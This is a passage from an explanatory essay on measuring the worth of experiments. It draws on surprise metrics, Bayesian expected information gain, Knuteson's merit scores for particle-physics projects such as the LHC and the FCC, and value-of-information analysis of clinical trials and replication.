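Among biomedical papers, those with the most surprising keywords were about twice as likely as a random paper to be hits, and those with the most surprising mix of journals were about four times as likely. Nearly half of the papers that scored highest on both were hits, about five times the rate for a random paper. Surprising work also tended to come from outsiders. Papers by researchers publishing for a field unusually far from their own were 3.5 times as likely to be hits. Patents with the most surprising combinations were about twice as likely to be hits.

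These figures are impressive, but they measure a different kind of surprise from the one the essay recommends. An unusual mix of keywords and journals does not show whether the result was unexpected. A team could combine two distant fields and find exactly what it predicted, or use the standard keywords of its own field and overturn a central belief. One of Shi and Evans's examples is the paper that introduced a computer system for searching databases of proteins and DNA. It scored in the 97th percentile for its mix of journals but only the 15th for its keywords. It is among the 15 most cited papers of all time because scientists use the tool, and Shi and Evans say that the tool was not itself a surprising biomedical discovery. They also did not change how anyone framed a paper, so they cannot say whether reframing the same findings would bring more citations. They point out that they studied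 only papers that had passed peer review, which may have removed many surprising ideas that were wrong.

Prize committees appear to judge differently. Nobel-winning papers had surprising keywords but a less surprising mix of journals than average. Shi and Evans think this is because disciplines award prizes and undervalue work that crosses their boundaries.

Measures of surprise can be improved by checking whether a surprising paper stayed surprising. *China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones* (2026) does this with prescience, the fall in a paper's surprisal in the two years after publication. If a combination had a probability of one in 1,024 when the paper came out and one in 64 two years later, its surprisal fell from 10 bits to 6, so the paper's prescience is 4 bits. This separates papers that others followed from papers that remained oddities. But others may follow a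 paper because of its authors' standing or by luck, and a whole field can follow a mistaken result.

Citations are similarly weak evidence of a result's worth. Dougherty and Horne examined 190 replication attempts, of which 80 succeeded, and found that citation counts did not help predict which ones would succeed. *Pandora's Box*, a column on research findings, describes three replication projects in psychology, economics and general science journals in which the studies that failed to replicate had more citations than those that succeeded. They still had more after the failures became public.

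## Can an experiment's value be calculated before it is run?

In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed that scientists who want knowledge calculate the expected information gain of each experiment they could run and choose the one with the most, as *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* explains. A funder can use this rule to decide which experiment to pay for, but cannot use citations, which come only after a paper is published. Statisticians have proposed other measures of the information in an experiment, and *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment* (Ginebra, 2007) reported no general agreement on what qualifies as one.

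### Designing an experiment by expected information

*Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) reviews the method that grew out of Lindley's idea. The method needs a prior for each hypothesis and a model that gives the probability of every outcome under each hypothesis, for each possible design. A computer works out which design has the highest expected information gain. The experimenter runs it, updates the probabilities of the hypotheses by Bayes's theorem, and repeats the process.

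Suppose a pharmacologist knows that the lowest effective dose of a drug is one of eight levels, all equally likely, and that one test shows whether a given dose works. As with the eight rival hypotheses discussed earlier, her best strategy is to halve the possibilities with each test. If she chooses each test after seeing the last result, three tests always find the dose. If she has to fix three doses in advance, she can only be sure of narrowing the answer to two levels.

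Choosing the best next experiment at each step does not always give the best sequence of experiments. Take the earlier example of an instrument with a 60% chance of working and a hypothesis with a prior of 0.9. Checking the instrument gives no information about the hypothesis by itself, so a planner that looks only one step ahead would skip the check and run the experiment. Running the experiment twice with the same instrument gives 0.06 bits in total, while checking the instrument and then running the experiment once gives 0.11 bits.

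The calculation is also slow, because the computer must update the probabilities separately for each possible outcome, and there may be infinitely many. Rainforth and colleagues describe a newer approach that helps with both problems. Researchers train a neural network on simulated experiments, rewarding it for the information gained over a whole series of experiments. During the real experiment, the network uses the results so far to choose each new design almost instantly.

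The calculated value of an experiment depends on the assumed model. If a farmer assumes that his harvest rises in a straight line with the amount of fertiliser, the most informative plan is to give half of his plots none and the other half the maximum, because two distant points fix a line best. Rainforth and colleagues point out that the calculation always chooses the extremes in such a case, whatever the prior. If the harvest really peaks at a medium dose and then falls back to where it started, both halves will yield the same and the farmer will conclude that fertiliser does nothing. Planting more plots in the same way would only make him more certain of this wrong conclusion. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) offers a modified method that does about as well as the standard one when the model is right and tends to do better when it is wrong.

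### Can a machine choose?

*Basic Experiment Planning via Information Metrics* (Lee and Harper, 2012) describes a robot in Gregor Mendel's position, before anyone knew the laws of inheritance. The robot is 99.9% sure that offspring always resemble their parents' species, and every pea plant it has seen had purple flowers. One year a white-flowered pea plant appears. The robot can cross any two living things, including a mouse and a lion, and has to decide what to do next.

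The robot gives even odds that the white colour is inherited and that the white plant belongs to the same species as the purple ones. A decisive test of either question would yield 1 bit of information. A decisive test of its claim about the lion, which it is 99.9% sure of, would yield only about 0.01 bits on average, so it should study the peas instead.

In the simulation, the first white flower was so improbable under the robot's model that it indicated 83 bits of possible improvement. This surprise led the robot to look at 100 more flowers on the same plant, in case the first was a fluke. They were all white, so the robot could then be confident of at least 68 bits.

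Lee and Harper also noticed that a robot that fully accepted or fully rejected each theory would never see a reason to test one. If it fully accepted a theory, it would be certain that the theory's predictions would succeed, so a success would change nothing. Tests have value only to someone who assigns theories probabilities between 0 and 1.

Some AI researchers use information gain, also called Bayesian surprise, as a reward for programs that learn by exploring. Such programs need good forecasts, because calculating the expected information from an experiment requires a probability for each possible result. Rainforth and colleagues note that scientists already have simulators for systems from quantum logic gates to the global climate, and automated planning suits those fields. Elsewhere the forecasts are much weaker. Models are still only modestly better than chance at predicting whether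 a result will replicate, which is probably easier than predicting a new result.

### Knuteson's price list for particle physics

In 2007 the physicist Bruce Knuteson, then at MIT, applied the same mathematics to entire research programmes. Committees in his field chose between projects costing up to billions of dollars, and he thought their discussions used remarkably few numbers. He suggested scoring a finished experiment by its information gain and a planned one by its expected information gain. He counted only differences that change physicists' understanding qualitatively. For example, whether the Higgs boson exists counts, but its exact mass doesn't. He used logarithms to base 10, so one of his units is 3.32 bits.

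He estimated how probable physicists had thought each finished result was beforehand. The tau is a heavy relative of the electron, and the J/psi is the particle that persuaded physicists that quarks were real. The W and Z bosons carry the force that causes some kinds of radioactivity. The two results about the Higgs boson were still hypothetical when he wrote.

| Result | Probability beforehand | Merit | Cost (millions of dollars) |
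|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery of the tau | 0.1% | 3 | 0.6 |
| Discovery of the J/psi | 1% | 2 | 10 |
| Proof that there is no Higgs boson | 5% | 1.3 | 5,000 |
| Discovery of the W and Z bosons | 95% | 0.02 | 500 |
| Discovery of the top quark | 95% | 0.02 | 50 |
| Discovery of the Higgs boson | 95% | 0.02 | 5,000 |

The tau scores over a hundred times as much as the W and Z, at about an 800th of the cost. In Physics World's *Research funding should reward unpredictability*, Knuteson attributes the greater fame of the W, Z and top quark to the larger groups that found them, which could promote them more widely.

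He took these probabilities from histories and from physicists who remembered the period. People may exaggerate how much a discovery surprised them once they know it mattered, but a large error would not change the ranking. If physicists had given the tau a 5% chance instead of 0.1%, it would still score 1.3, nearly 60 times as much as the W and Z.

The Tevatron, at Fermilab near Chicago, was the world's most powerful collider, and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva, was about to surpass it.

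| Proposal | Merit | Cost (millions of dollars) | Merit per million dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| All searches at the LHC | 7 | 5,000 | 0.001 |
| Search of all the Tevatron's recent data for anything odd | 1.4 | 0.3 | 5 |
| Test of whether muons can turn into electrons | 0.2 | 100 | 0.002 |
| Search for the Higgs boson at the Tevatron | 0.002 | 10 | 0.0002 |

The search for the Higgs boson at the Tevatron scores so badly because it was unlikely to change anyone's mind. Physicists were 95% sure that the particle existed, and Knuteson gave the Tevatron only a 10% chance of seeing it if it did. Not seeing it would have lowered their confidence only to about 94.5%. The search through all the data scores well because it covered some 10,000 kinds of measurement at once and other people had already paid to collect the data.

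### What the LHC found

Knuteson estimated a 90% chance that the LHC would make a significant discovery within five years, and a 10% chance that it would find only the Standard Model Higgs boson.

Physicists at CERN found the Higgs boson in 2012. By December 2026 the LHC had also produced many new combinations of quarks, but it had found no elementary particle that the Standard Model lacks. Knuteson told Physics World that an unexpected new combination of quarks would add very little to our understanding of nature. Canelli (2026) writes in *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth* that the model still describes an enormous range of phenomena with astonishing accuracy, although it cannot account for dark matter.

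So the outcome with the 10% chance happened. Its merit is log₁₀(1/0.1) = 1, or 3.3 bits, compared with an expected merit of about 7. That is still about 45 times the merit of discovering the Higgs boson alone, because nearly all of the surprise came from finding nothing else. Many physicists had hoped for more and were disappointed, but by Knuteson's measure the result was one of the more informative in the history of the field.

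Forecasts made with 90% confidence should fail one time in ten, so this failure alone doesn't prove that Knuteson was overconfident. But it is evidence that he was, because someone who gave the LHC only a 30% chance of finding anything beyond the Higgs boson would have assigned the actual outcome a probability of 70%, seven times Knuteson's 10%.

### Where the 90% came from

Knuteson started with what physicists expected in 1990. He assumed that an undiscovered particle existed, probably with a mass close to or slightly above those of the W and Z, and wrote a formula for the probability of each mass. He then removed the masses and interaction strengths that earlier colliders had ruled out, and calculated how much of the remainder the LHC could reach.

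The 90% came largely from the formula's assumptions. The formula gives only about a 1% chance that the new particle has a mass above 1,000 GeV, roughly eight times the mass of the Higgs boson, and it doesn't separately account for the possibility that there is nothing new to find. Each time an earlier collider found nothing, the calculation moved the probability of the masses that collider had ruled out to the remaining masses, most of which the LHC could reach. Knuteson said his starting point reflected a "prejudice".

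His prior for the muon experiment is easier to criticise because he set out its parts. He used polls of more than 600 physicists at seminars to estimate a 35% chance that supersymmetry, a theory in which every known particle has a heavier partner, is true at energies that colliders could soon reach. He then assumed a 50% chance that, if it were, muons would turn into electrons often enough for the experiment to detect it. Multiplying the two gives 18%. He thought the prior could reasonably be twice or half as large, which would change the merit by less than a factor of two.

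### How many discoveries are possible?

The score for the LHC depends even more on another assumption. Knuteson supposed that, if the LHC discovered something, physicists would be able to tell which of about 100 million different explanations was right. If N is the number of explanations, all equally likely, and p is the chance of a discovery, the expected merit is

merit = p × log₁₀(1/p) + (1 − p) × log₁₀(1/(1 − p)) + p × log₁₀(N)

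The first two terms measure what physicists would learn from finding out whether there is a discovery. For the LHC, these add up to 0.14. The last term measures what they would learn from identifying the discovery, and comes to 7.2, or 98% of the total.

| Number of explanations (N) | LHC, p = 0.9 | Search of Tevatron data, p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| 1 million | 5.5 | 1.4 |
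| 100 million | 7.3 | 1.8 |

If the only question is whether anything new turns up, the Tevatron search scores higher than the LHC, because its 20% chance of a discovery is closer to 50% than the LHC's 90% chance. The LHC does better as a discovery is divided among more possible explanations. Knuteson used 100 million explanations for the LHC and 1 million for the Tevatron, and gave only a rough argument for either number. He also assumed that a discovery at the LHC would leave no doubt about its explanation, which is a strong assumption for a single machine.

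The Tevatron's score is generous for a different reason. Half of its 20% came from data that physicists had already searched without finding anything, as Knuteson reports in the same paper. Counting only the remaining 10% cuts its merit to about 0.7, though at $300,000 it would still have been a bargain.

Knuteson anticipated the objection that he had only replaced one matter of judgement with another. He replied that committees already make these judgements every time they allocate money, and that it is better to make them openly. He also claimed that most of his conclusions hold for any reasonable choice of probabilities. This is true of the ranking of finished results and of the gap in merit per dollar between the LHC and the Tevatron search, which is far too large for any of these changes to close. But the expected merit of the LHC could be 0.14 or 7.3, depending on how finely someone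 divides the discoveries. He admitted to Physics World that the method needs agreement on which discoveries are "qualitatively new".

### Outcomes that nobody listed

In *Scientific Promise*, the philosopher of science Enno Fischer describes a similar calculation without precise numbers. An experiment's expected epistemic gain is the sum of the knowledge gained from each possible outcome, weighted by that outcome's probability. The gain can include new data, new methods and trained researchers. The larger this sum is and the less the experiment costs, the more it is worth pursuing. Fischer describes three kinds of uncertainty that make the sum hard to work out.

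**Outcome uncertainty** is not knowing which of the possible results will occur. Scientists can reduce the risk of learning nothing by designing an experiment so that every foreseeable result is informative. For example, physicists in the 1980s reasoned that the LHC "had to find something", because without a Higgs boson or something else in its place, the Standard Model's calculations would contradict a basic principle of quantum mechanics at energies the LHC could reach.

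But an experiment that is guaranteed to give an answer may still provide little information. On Knuteson's figure of 95%, finding out for certain whether the Higgs boson exists had an expected merit of only 0.09, or 0.29 bits. The same answer can score much higher on Fischer's measure, which counts importance as well as surprise. However, two people can disagree about how important an answer is, and they have no calculation to settle it.

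**Modal uncertainty** is not knowing which results are possible. Nobody had listed the cosmic background radiation or pulsars as possibilities before they were discovered. In 1967 radio astronomers at the Mullard Radio Astronomy Observatory in Cambridge noticed a source that pulsed regularly. Their recorders responded unusually quickly for the time, and slower ones could have blurred the pulses into a steady signal. Astronomers later concluded that the source was a rapidly spinning collapsed star.

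A funder could reserve some probability for "something else", but this adds little to the calculated value. If the unlisted result has a 1% chance, it adds 0.01 × log₂(100), or 0.07 bits, to the entropy of the outcome. The calculation can't assign the result a higher value, because nobody can say which beliefs it would change. That value looks far too low for the discovery of pulsars. But the famous cases don't show what the right figure would be, because they leave out all the sensitive instruments that found nothing unexpected.

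Fischer suggests looking for features of an experiment that tend to bring gains whatever the result, which he calls experimental virtues. They include a clear signal, precision, direct observation and broad sensitivity, the ability to respond to many different conditions. Simplicity and continuity with earlier experiments keep the cost down. The virtues often conflict. The muon experiment at Fermilab, for example, measured one number with extraordinary precision but was of no use for anything else.

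The right balance depends on the experiment's purpose. A test of a hypothesis needs a clear signal and high precision, while an exploratory experiment, which starts without a hypothesis, needs breadth. In 1820 André-Marie Ampère, with no theory to test, moved a magnetic needle to many positions around a wire carrying an electric current and found that the needle settles at right angles to the wire. Lindley's method could not have valued this experiment, because it needs a list of hypotheses and Ampère had none. Knuteson's measure does reward breadth across the outcomes on its list. His search of all the Tevatron's data scores about 20,000 times as high as a search of the same data for one hypothetical particle, the gluino.

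**Value uncertainty** is not knowing how much a result will turn out to matter. Knuteson (2009), in *A Quantitative Measure of Theoretical Scientific Merit*, scored Einstein's papers on general relativity. He assumed that scientists would have given the theory a probability of one in ten billion in 1905, that the papers had raised this to 2% by 1917, and that the eclipse measurements raised it to 90% in 1919. The papers have a merit of about 0.2 when judged in 1917 and 7.5 when judged in 1919, although Einstein had done little more for the theory in between. The eclipse measurements, also judged in 1919, have a merit of 1.4. A funder who calculated the merit of Einstein's work in 1917 would have underestimated it by a factor of almost 40, even with every probability correct for its time.

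### The next collider

Physicists are now having this argument about a successor to the LHC. The Future Circular Collider (FCC) would occupy a 91-kilometre tunnel under France and Switzerland. Its first stage, the FCC-ee, would collide electrons with positrons to make precise measurements. A later stage could collide protons at more than six times the LHC's energy.

*CERN Council updates the European Strategy* (CERN Courier, 2026) reports that the council of the member states, meeting in Budapest on 22 May, recommended the FCC-ee as the preferred next flagship project. Canelli says the vote was unanimous. The council did not approve construction. CERN plans for it to be able to decide on construction by 2028, after considering the project's scientific, technical and financial feasibility and public consultations in France and Switzerland. In *Regrouping for success* (2026), Fountas, who presides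 over the council, recalls that physicists fought passionately for their rival proposals.

The main difficulty with the LHC's successor is funding. WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026) put the cost at about 16 billion euros in October and predicted difficult negotiations. Canelli says the project needs more than CERN's present budget. Fischer says the FCC would cost at least $30 billion and take up to 70 years.

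Supporters of the FCC-ee emphasise the breadth of its research. The European Physical Society says that it would offer the "broadest exploratory programme in fundamental physics" and would address open questions about the Higgs boson. Canelli, a particle physicist, adds that the Standard Model does not explain dark matter or why the universe contains so much more matter than antimatter. Feresin (2026), in *Can CERN’s $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?*, describes the science as settled and only the funding as open.

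The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, who called predictions overrated, has long opposed building a larger collider now. She argues that physicists had confident reasons to expect new particles at the LHC, that those reasons failed, and that no data since then points to new particles within reach of the next machine. Knuteson's 90% is a good example of that confidence. She would rather spend the money on smaller experiments. Supporters can reply that precise measurements are still worth making, because they do not depend on guessing the masses of new particles correctly. But the argument that the LHC had to find something cannot be reused now that the Higgs boson has been discovered, and nobody has an equally strong one for the FCC.

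4gravitons' *A Scale of “Sure-Thing-Ness” for Experiments*, a physicist's blog post, suggests that such disputes are often about what type of experiment is being proposed. A voyage into the unknown is sure to teach something, because nobody has measured anything there before. A test of a definite theory can decisively refute it. An experiment that is "just looking" may never see anything. People have placed a new collider in each of these categories.

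Under Knuteson's method, both sides could agree on the odds of a discovery and still disagree about the experiment's value. Suppose both give the FCC-ee a 10% chance of finding something that the Standard Model cannot explain. If they count only whether it finds something, the expected information gain is 0.47 bits. If physicists could then pick out the right explanation from 100 million, the gain is 3.1 bits.

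If the same $19 billion paid for 1,000 smaller experiments at $19 million each, and each decisively answered a separate question with a 10% chance of a surprise, together they would yield an expected 469 bits. The collider cannot come close on either count, so anyone who counts bits and treats all questions alike should never build one.

Supporters of the collider can reasonably reply that it would make many separate measurements, which this calculation treats as one, and that a bit of information about what the universe is made of may be worth more than a bit about something else. But a funder would need a way to weigh one question against another, and Fischer doubts that any meaningful comparison exists when the experiments come from widely different fields.

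## When is an expected result still worth paying for?

A funder choosing between questions can ask what somebody would do differently after learning each answer. The value of information is how much better a decision should turn out, on average, if the person making it learns the result first.

### An ointment and an injection

Suppose a doctor can give her patients a new ointment or leave them untreated. The ointment either helps everyone or harms everyone, and she thinks there is an 80% chance that it helps. Helping a patient counts as +100, harming one as −100 and leaving one untreated as 0.

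1. Without a trial she would use the ointment, because 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60, which is better than 0.
2. After a perfect trial she would use it only if it helps. She can therefore expect 0.8 × 100 = 80.
3. The trial is worth the difference, which is 20 per patient.

Now suppose she is deciding about an injection that has a 95% chance of helping (+100) and a 5% chance of doing serious harm (−1,000). Without a trial she would give it, because its expected value is 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45. After a perfect trial she would give it only if it helps, which raises the expected value to 95, so the trial is worth 50 per patient. The result is much easier to predict than that of the ointment trial, but this trial is worth two and a half times as much because it prevents serious harm in the other 5% of cases.

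Health economists use a general formula for this, which *Expected Value of Sample Information to Guide the Design* sets out for clinical trials:

value of perfect information = E[max U(d, θ)] − max E[U(d, θ)]

Here d is the decision, θ is the true state, U is how good the outcome is, and E is the average over the possible states. The doctor chooses after learning θ in the first term and before learning it in the second.

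Most tests are imperfect. Suppose a cheap test gives a warning 70% of the time if a treatment is harmful and 30% of the time if it is helpful.

| | Ointment | Injection |
|---|---|---|
| Expected information from a perfect trial | 0.72 bits | 0.29 bits |
| Value of a perfect trial | 20 | 50 |
| Expected information from the cheap test | 0.08 bits | 0.02 bits |
| Value of the cheap test | 0 | 6.5 |

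A warning about the ointment would lower the chance that it helps from 80% to 63%, but the doctor would still use it, so the test is worth nothing to her. A warning about the injection would lower the chance that it helps only from 95% to 89%, but that is enough to make her stop using it. The test is therefore worth more for the injection, even though it provides less information about the injection than about the ointment.

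Information that could not change any decision has no value in this sense. That is a narrow sense of value, because people also want to know things for their own sake, and a result that changes no decision today may change one in thirty years. Funders of basic research can seldom predict which later decisions a result will affect.

### Can free evidence do harm?

The philosopher A. J. Ayer asked in 1957 why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence. Someone betting on a horse can work out its chances from the fact that the champion jockey is riding it, or from that fact and a dozen others, and both probabilities can be correct given the facts used. The statistician I. J. Good answered Ayer in 1967 with a theorem. If evidence is free, a person who looks at it before choosing can expect to do at least as well as she would by choosing without it. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson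 and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, explain the proof with an analogy. A government that wants to make incomes as high as possible can choose one tax system for the whole country or the best system for each state. Choosing state by state cannot do worse, because the government could still choose the same system everywhere. Similarly, someone who has seen the evidence can choose the best act for each possible result, including the act she would have chosen anyway. She gains nothing only if the same act is best whatever the result, as with the cheap test of the ointment.

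The theorem depends on several conditions:

- The evidence costs no money, time or opportunity.
- Looking at it does not change how well any of the options would turn out.
- The person knows that she will update by Bayes's theorem and then choose the option with the highest expected value.
- She will know exactly what she has learned.

Philosophers have found exceptions where these conditions fail. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives the example of someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography. Reading a summary of the novel's plot is free, but it spoils the novel. Medical researchers face a similar problem because patients who know which treatment they received may report different results. One solution is not to tell them.

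Ahmed and Salow's example is an unmarked clock with one hand and 60 possible positions. A glance narrows the hand's position only to the true one and its two neighbours. If the hand is at 53, the viewer is left with 52, 53 and 54, and since two of those are even, she should think an even number more likely. The glance misleads her about odd and even wherever the hand is. If bets on odd and even cost 60 cents each and a winning bet pays $1, she will buy the losing bet if she looks and neither bet if she doesn't. The example requires that she cannot tell exactly what evidence the glance gave her, which some philosophers deny is possible.

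Schwarz also describes a psychologist who works out which of two boxes you would take if you had no evidence, and puts $1 in that box. Someone then offers you a note saying where the dollar is, and you think the note has a 90% chance of being right. If you ignore the note, you can expect to get the dollar. If you read it, you will follow it and get the dollar only 90% of the time. Good's proof values the uninformed choice at 50 cents because neither box looks better, but this is too low, since the dollar is in the box you would choose without the note.

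In *The epistemic value of experiments*, Pruss (2026) raised a puzzle about measuring the value of evidence in bits. A coin is on the ground, and you know there is a 75% chance you will look at it. If you look, you learn 1 bit about the coin and, by finding out that you looked, log₂(1/0.75) = 0.4 bits about yourself. If you don't look, you learn log₂(1/0.25) = 2 bits about yourself (Pruss's post gives 4, but the conclusion is the same). So you would collect more bits by not looking.

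Pruss concludes that it will be hard to state the principle that experiments improve our knowledge. One reply is that someone who refuses to look in order to gain the 2 bits should have expected to refuse, so refusing tells her very little. Another is that the puzzle depends on counting every bit equally. If the coin matters to a decision and her habits don't, looking is better.

These exceptions are unusual, and Good's theorem holds for most research that learning the result wouldn't spoil. But research is never free, so a funder has to compare its value with its cost.

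### Weighting knowledge by revenue

Knuteson's original measure of scientific merit treats the big questions within a field as equally important and cannot compare fields. In *Capitalist Science* (2011), he proposed that markets should decide what each answer is worth. The US government would tax companies' revenue at about 1% and pay the money to the people whose research made the products possible. He expected this to raise about $200 billion a year in a $20 trillion economy.

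Under Knuteson's proposal, scientists would publish their results in a public database of hypotheses, each with a current probability. A two-week auction would set the starting probability of each new hypothesis. Each company would list the hypotheses that have to be true, or false, for its product to work. A study's payment would depend on the product's revenue and on the logarithm of the ratio by which the study changed a hypothesis's probability. Researchers who moved the probability the wrong way would have to pay. Knuteson calculates that, as with the logarithmic score for forecasts, scientists who don't mind risk would do best by publishing what they believe.

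His example is an imaginary cancer drug with revenue of $4.2 billion, which gives the researchers $42 million to share. The drug depends on three hypotheses. Kathy raises the probability of one from about one in 140,000 to near certainty, and her company receives $20.9 million. Dawn's quick study raises the probability of another from 0.02% to 3%, and she receives $8.8 million. Mary's thorough study then raises it to near certainty, but she receives only $6.2 million. Later Anne thinks she has found a mistake in Mary's work and lowers the probability to 99.99%. Mary checks and defends her result, and earns $200.

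The $200 is a fair price for the change in probability but too low a price for the check. Suppose a company is about to spend $500 million developing the drug when Anne publishes her doubts. If there is a 0.01% chance the money will be wasted, a decisive check is worth 0.0001 × $500 million to that company, or $50,000.

Knuteson's system would also pay little for the trial of the injection. If the injection works, the trial raises the probability only from 95% to 100%, so it earns less than half a percent of what Kathy's study would earn at the same revenue. If the injection is dangerous, nobody will sell it, so there is no revenue to share. Revenue doesn't measure the benefit of knowledge that stops a product from being sold. Knuteson accepts that scientists whose work is unlikely to lead to technology within a young person's lifetime would lose out.

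### Real uncertainty in clinical trials

Medicine limits how predictable an experiment may be. In a randomised trial, doctors assign patients at random to the new treatment or the old one, which is unethical if they already know which is better. The required uncertainty is called equipoise, which *Evidence-based uncertainty* defines as rational uncertainty among the expert community. An individual doctor may therefore favour one treatment, as long as experts as a whole have not settled the question.

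If researchers follow this rule, new treatments should win about as often as they lose. Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues (2012), in *New treatments compared to established treatments in randomized trials*, tested this on 743 publicly funded trials with 297,744 patients. They used only groups of trials that someone had listed from the start, so that unpublished failures would count too. Slightly more than half of the new treatments beat the old ones, but few by much. On average, new treatments lowered the death rate by about 5%. This pattern had held for half a century. The trials were less than 1% of all randomised trials, and none had a commercial sponsor.

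Djulbegovic and colleagues think this is good news. They argue that if researchers could predict the results with 80% certainty, most patients and doctors would refuse to have treatments assigned at random, and the system of trials would probably collapse.

The even split probably means that researchers can't tell which treatments will work. The split alone doesn't prove this, because it would also occur if they were sure of success in half of their trials and sure of failure in the rest. But few researchers would spend years on a treatment they expected to fail. They are also too hopeful. Jansen, Groenwold and Dekkers (2025), in *The role of research ethics committees in addressing optimism*, examined 50 Dutch trials and found that 80% had planned for a larger effect than they observed.

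More recent data come mostly from cancer research. *An Evidenced-Based Prior for Estimating the Treatment Effect* (Sherry, Msaouel and colleagues, 2024) covers 415 large trials published between 2004 and 2020, including commercial ones. The trials' researchers claimed that the new treatment was better in 52% of them and worse in 2%, and made neither claim in 46%. This success rate is not directly comparable with Djulbegovic's, because a treatment can do slightly better than its rival without the difference being statistically significant. *Treatment success in pragmatic randomised controlled trials* reports that in an older set of US cancer trials, 24% of results significantly favoured the new treatment, while the researchers preferred it in 41% of comparisons.

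A few new treatments also do far better than the average. In *Estimation of an Upper Limit on the Maximum Effect*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues analysed 984 comparisons from 716 cancer trials run between 1955 and 2018 and found no sign of an upper limit on how well a new treatment can do. They estimate that running two or three times as many trials would double or triple the chance of finding a treatment with a dramatic effect. The estimate relies on a few extreme results, and the largest of these is very uncertain.

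Equipoise means that the doctor is unsure which treatment to choose, which, unlike Norvig's coin flip, can happen when the result is predictable. Suppose the chance that the injection does serious harm is one in 11 instead of one in 20. Giving it and withholding it are then equally good on average, because 10/11 × 100 = 1/11 × 1,000. The injection still has a 91% chance of helping, and a perfect trial would provide only 0.44 bits of information. Yet the trial is worth 91 per patient, more than at any other probability of harm. A perfect trial is worth most when the doctor has no reason to prefer either option, which happens at even odds only if the possible benefit and harm are the same size.

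Value of information can also conflict with equipoise. At the original 5% risk, the doctor would rather give the injection, which does 45 units of good per patient on average. If a trial withheld it from 500 patients, they would lose an expected 22,500 units in total. If the trial settled the question, the gain of 50 units per later patient would make up for that loss after 450 patients. A funder who only adds up benefits would run the trial. Supporters of equipoise would refuse, because they believe doctors owe each patient the best available care and should not trade that for the benefit of others. The arithmetic can't settle this disagreement, but it shows how much benefit can be lost by following equipoise.

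### Does a treatment need another trial?

In *The irrelevance of inference* (1999), the health economist Karl Claxton argued that a health service should choose the treatment with the highest expected benefit, whether or not its advantage is statistically significant. If the service waits for significance, its patients will on average get the worse treatment in the meantime. Uncertainty matters to the separate decision of whether to pay for more evidence.

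For that decision, economists multiply the value of perfect information per patient by the number of future patients. The product is the most that any further research on the question could be worth. A perfect trial of the ointment is worth 20 per patient, so it is worth 20,000 if 1,000 people will need the ointment and 20 million if a million will. The trial provides 0.72 bits in both cases. Economists then estimate the value of a particular trial, which will leave some uncertainty, and subtract its cost.

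Yang, Bestwick and colleagues (2025), in *The cost-effectiveness of penicillin allergy assessment pathway (PAAP)*, did this for a British programme of allergy tests. About 6% of patients in UK general practice have a penicillin allergy on their records, often by mistake, and so get other antibiotics that may suit them less well. A trial of 811 adults had compared routine testing with usual care, but the COVID-19 pandemic stopped it early.

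On average, testing saved £83 per patient over five years and slightly improved health. If a year of healthy life is valued at £20,000, the total benefit was £806 per patient. The probability that testing was worth its cost was only 48%, but the average benefit was still positive because the gain if testing works is larger than the loss if it doesn't. If Claxton is right, the health service should adopt the tests now and decide separately whether to run another trial.

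Yang and colleagues estimated that a second trial, with 1,267 people, would cost £2.4 million and save £19.6 million over the next ten years by preventing wrong decisions. The trial therefore seems well worth its cost, but the estimate depends on the model. When they regrouped the patients by whether they had actually taken the test, the probability that testing was worthwhile fell to about 20%. The estimate also assumes that doctors will follow the new evidence. If they carried on as before, the second trial would save none of this money.

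Adopting a treatment can also make the next trial harder to run, since few patients will accept a 50% chance of not getting a treatment they could have outside the trial. Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2012), in *Informing a decision framework for when NICE should recommend the use*, therefore considered when NICE, which advises the health service in England on treatments, should approve a treatment only as part of a research programme.

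### Replication, calibration and precise measurement

Re-testing an established medical practice can be worth the money even when most people expect the result to confirm it. *Broad Medical Uncertainty and the ethical obligation for openness* describes a review by Vinay Prasad and colleagues of 363 such re-tests, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* over ten years. In 40% of them the newer practice was no better than the one it had replaced, and another 22% were inconclusive. Researchers probably choose to re-test practices they doubt, so the failure rate for medicine as a whole may be lower. But the value of a re-test depends on how many people receive the treatment as well as on the chance that the treatment fails. The re-tests that confirmed a practice were also useful, because they gave doctors better reason to continue it.

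A replication can also make an earlier study useful. A single cheap test of the ointment is worth nothing, because the doctor would keep using the ointment whatever the result. If she runs two independent cheap tests and both give a warning, the chance that the ointment helps falls to 42%, and she will stop using it. The pair is worth 2.6 per patient, but a funder who valued each test separately would pay for neither.

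At some point, repeating a study is no longer worthwhile, so researchers need a rule for when to stop. *Update to Trial Forge Guidance 2* (2026) concerns studies of how to run trials, such as how to recruit patients. The earlier guidance used five criteria to decide whether to repeat such a study, but the evidence was so limited that applying them would hardly ever have led anyone to stop. The update adds a sixth criterion, based on value of information, which takes account of limited time and money.

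Scientists calibrate an instrument by checking it against something already known, and they hope the result won't surprise them. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a hospital's blood-sugar meter is faulty, and that a faulty meter would lead to wrong doses costing £50,000. A check that would catch the fault is worth up to £500, although its result carries only 0.08 bits of information on average. Scientists also need calibration to interpret later results. Astronomers would have learned nothing about gravity from a reliable check of the suspect telescope mirror at Sobral in 1919, but they would have known whether to count the photographs taken with it.

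Precise measurement matters when a decision depends on how large something is. In the Dutch trials, the typical planned effect was 0.60 standard deviations and the typical observed effect was 0.43. The number of patients a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so a trial planned for an effect of 0.60 when the true effect is 0.43 recruits about half as many as it should. Its chance of detecting the effect falls from a planned 80% to about 52%. Sherry and colleagues estimate that the typical large cancer trial has a 49% chance of detecting the true effect of its treatment. Among the 199 trials that did not claim success, they found 34 in which the new treatment had more than a 90% chance of being better. More precise estimates of effects, even when the results are unsurprising, would help researchers plan trials large enough to detect them.

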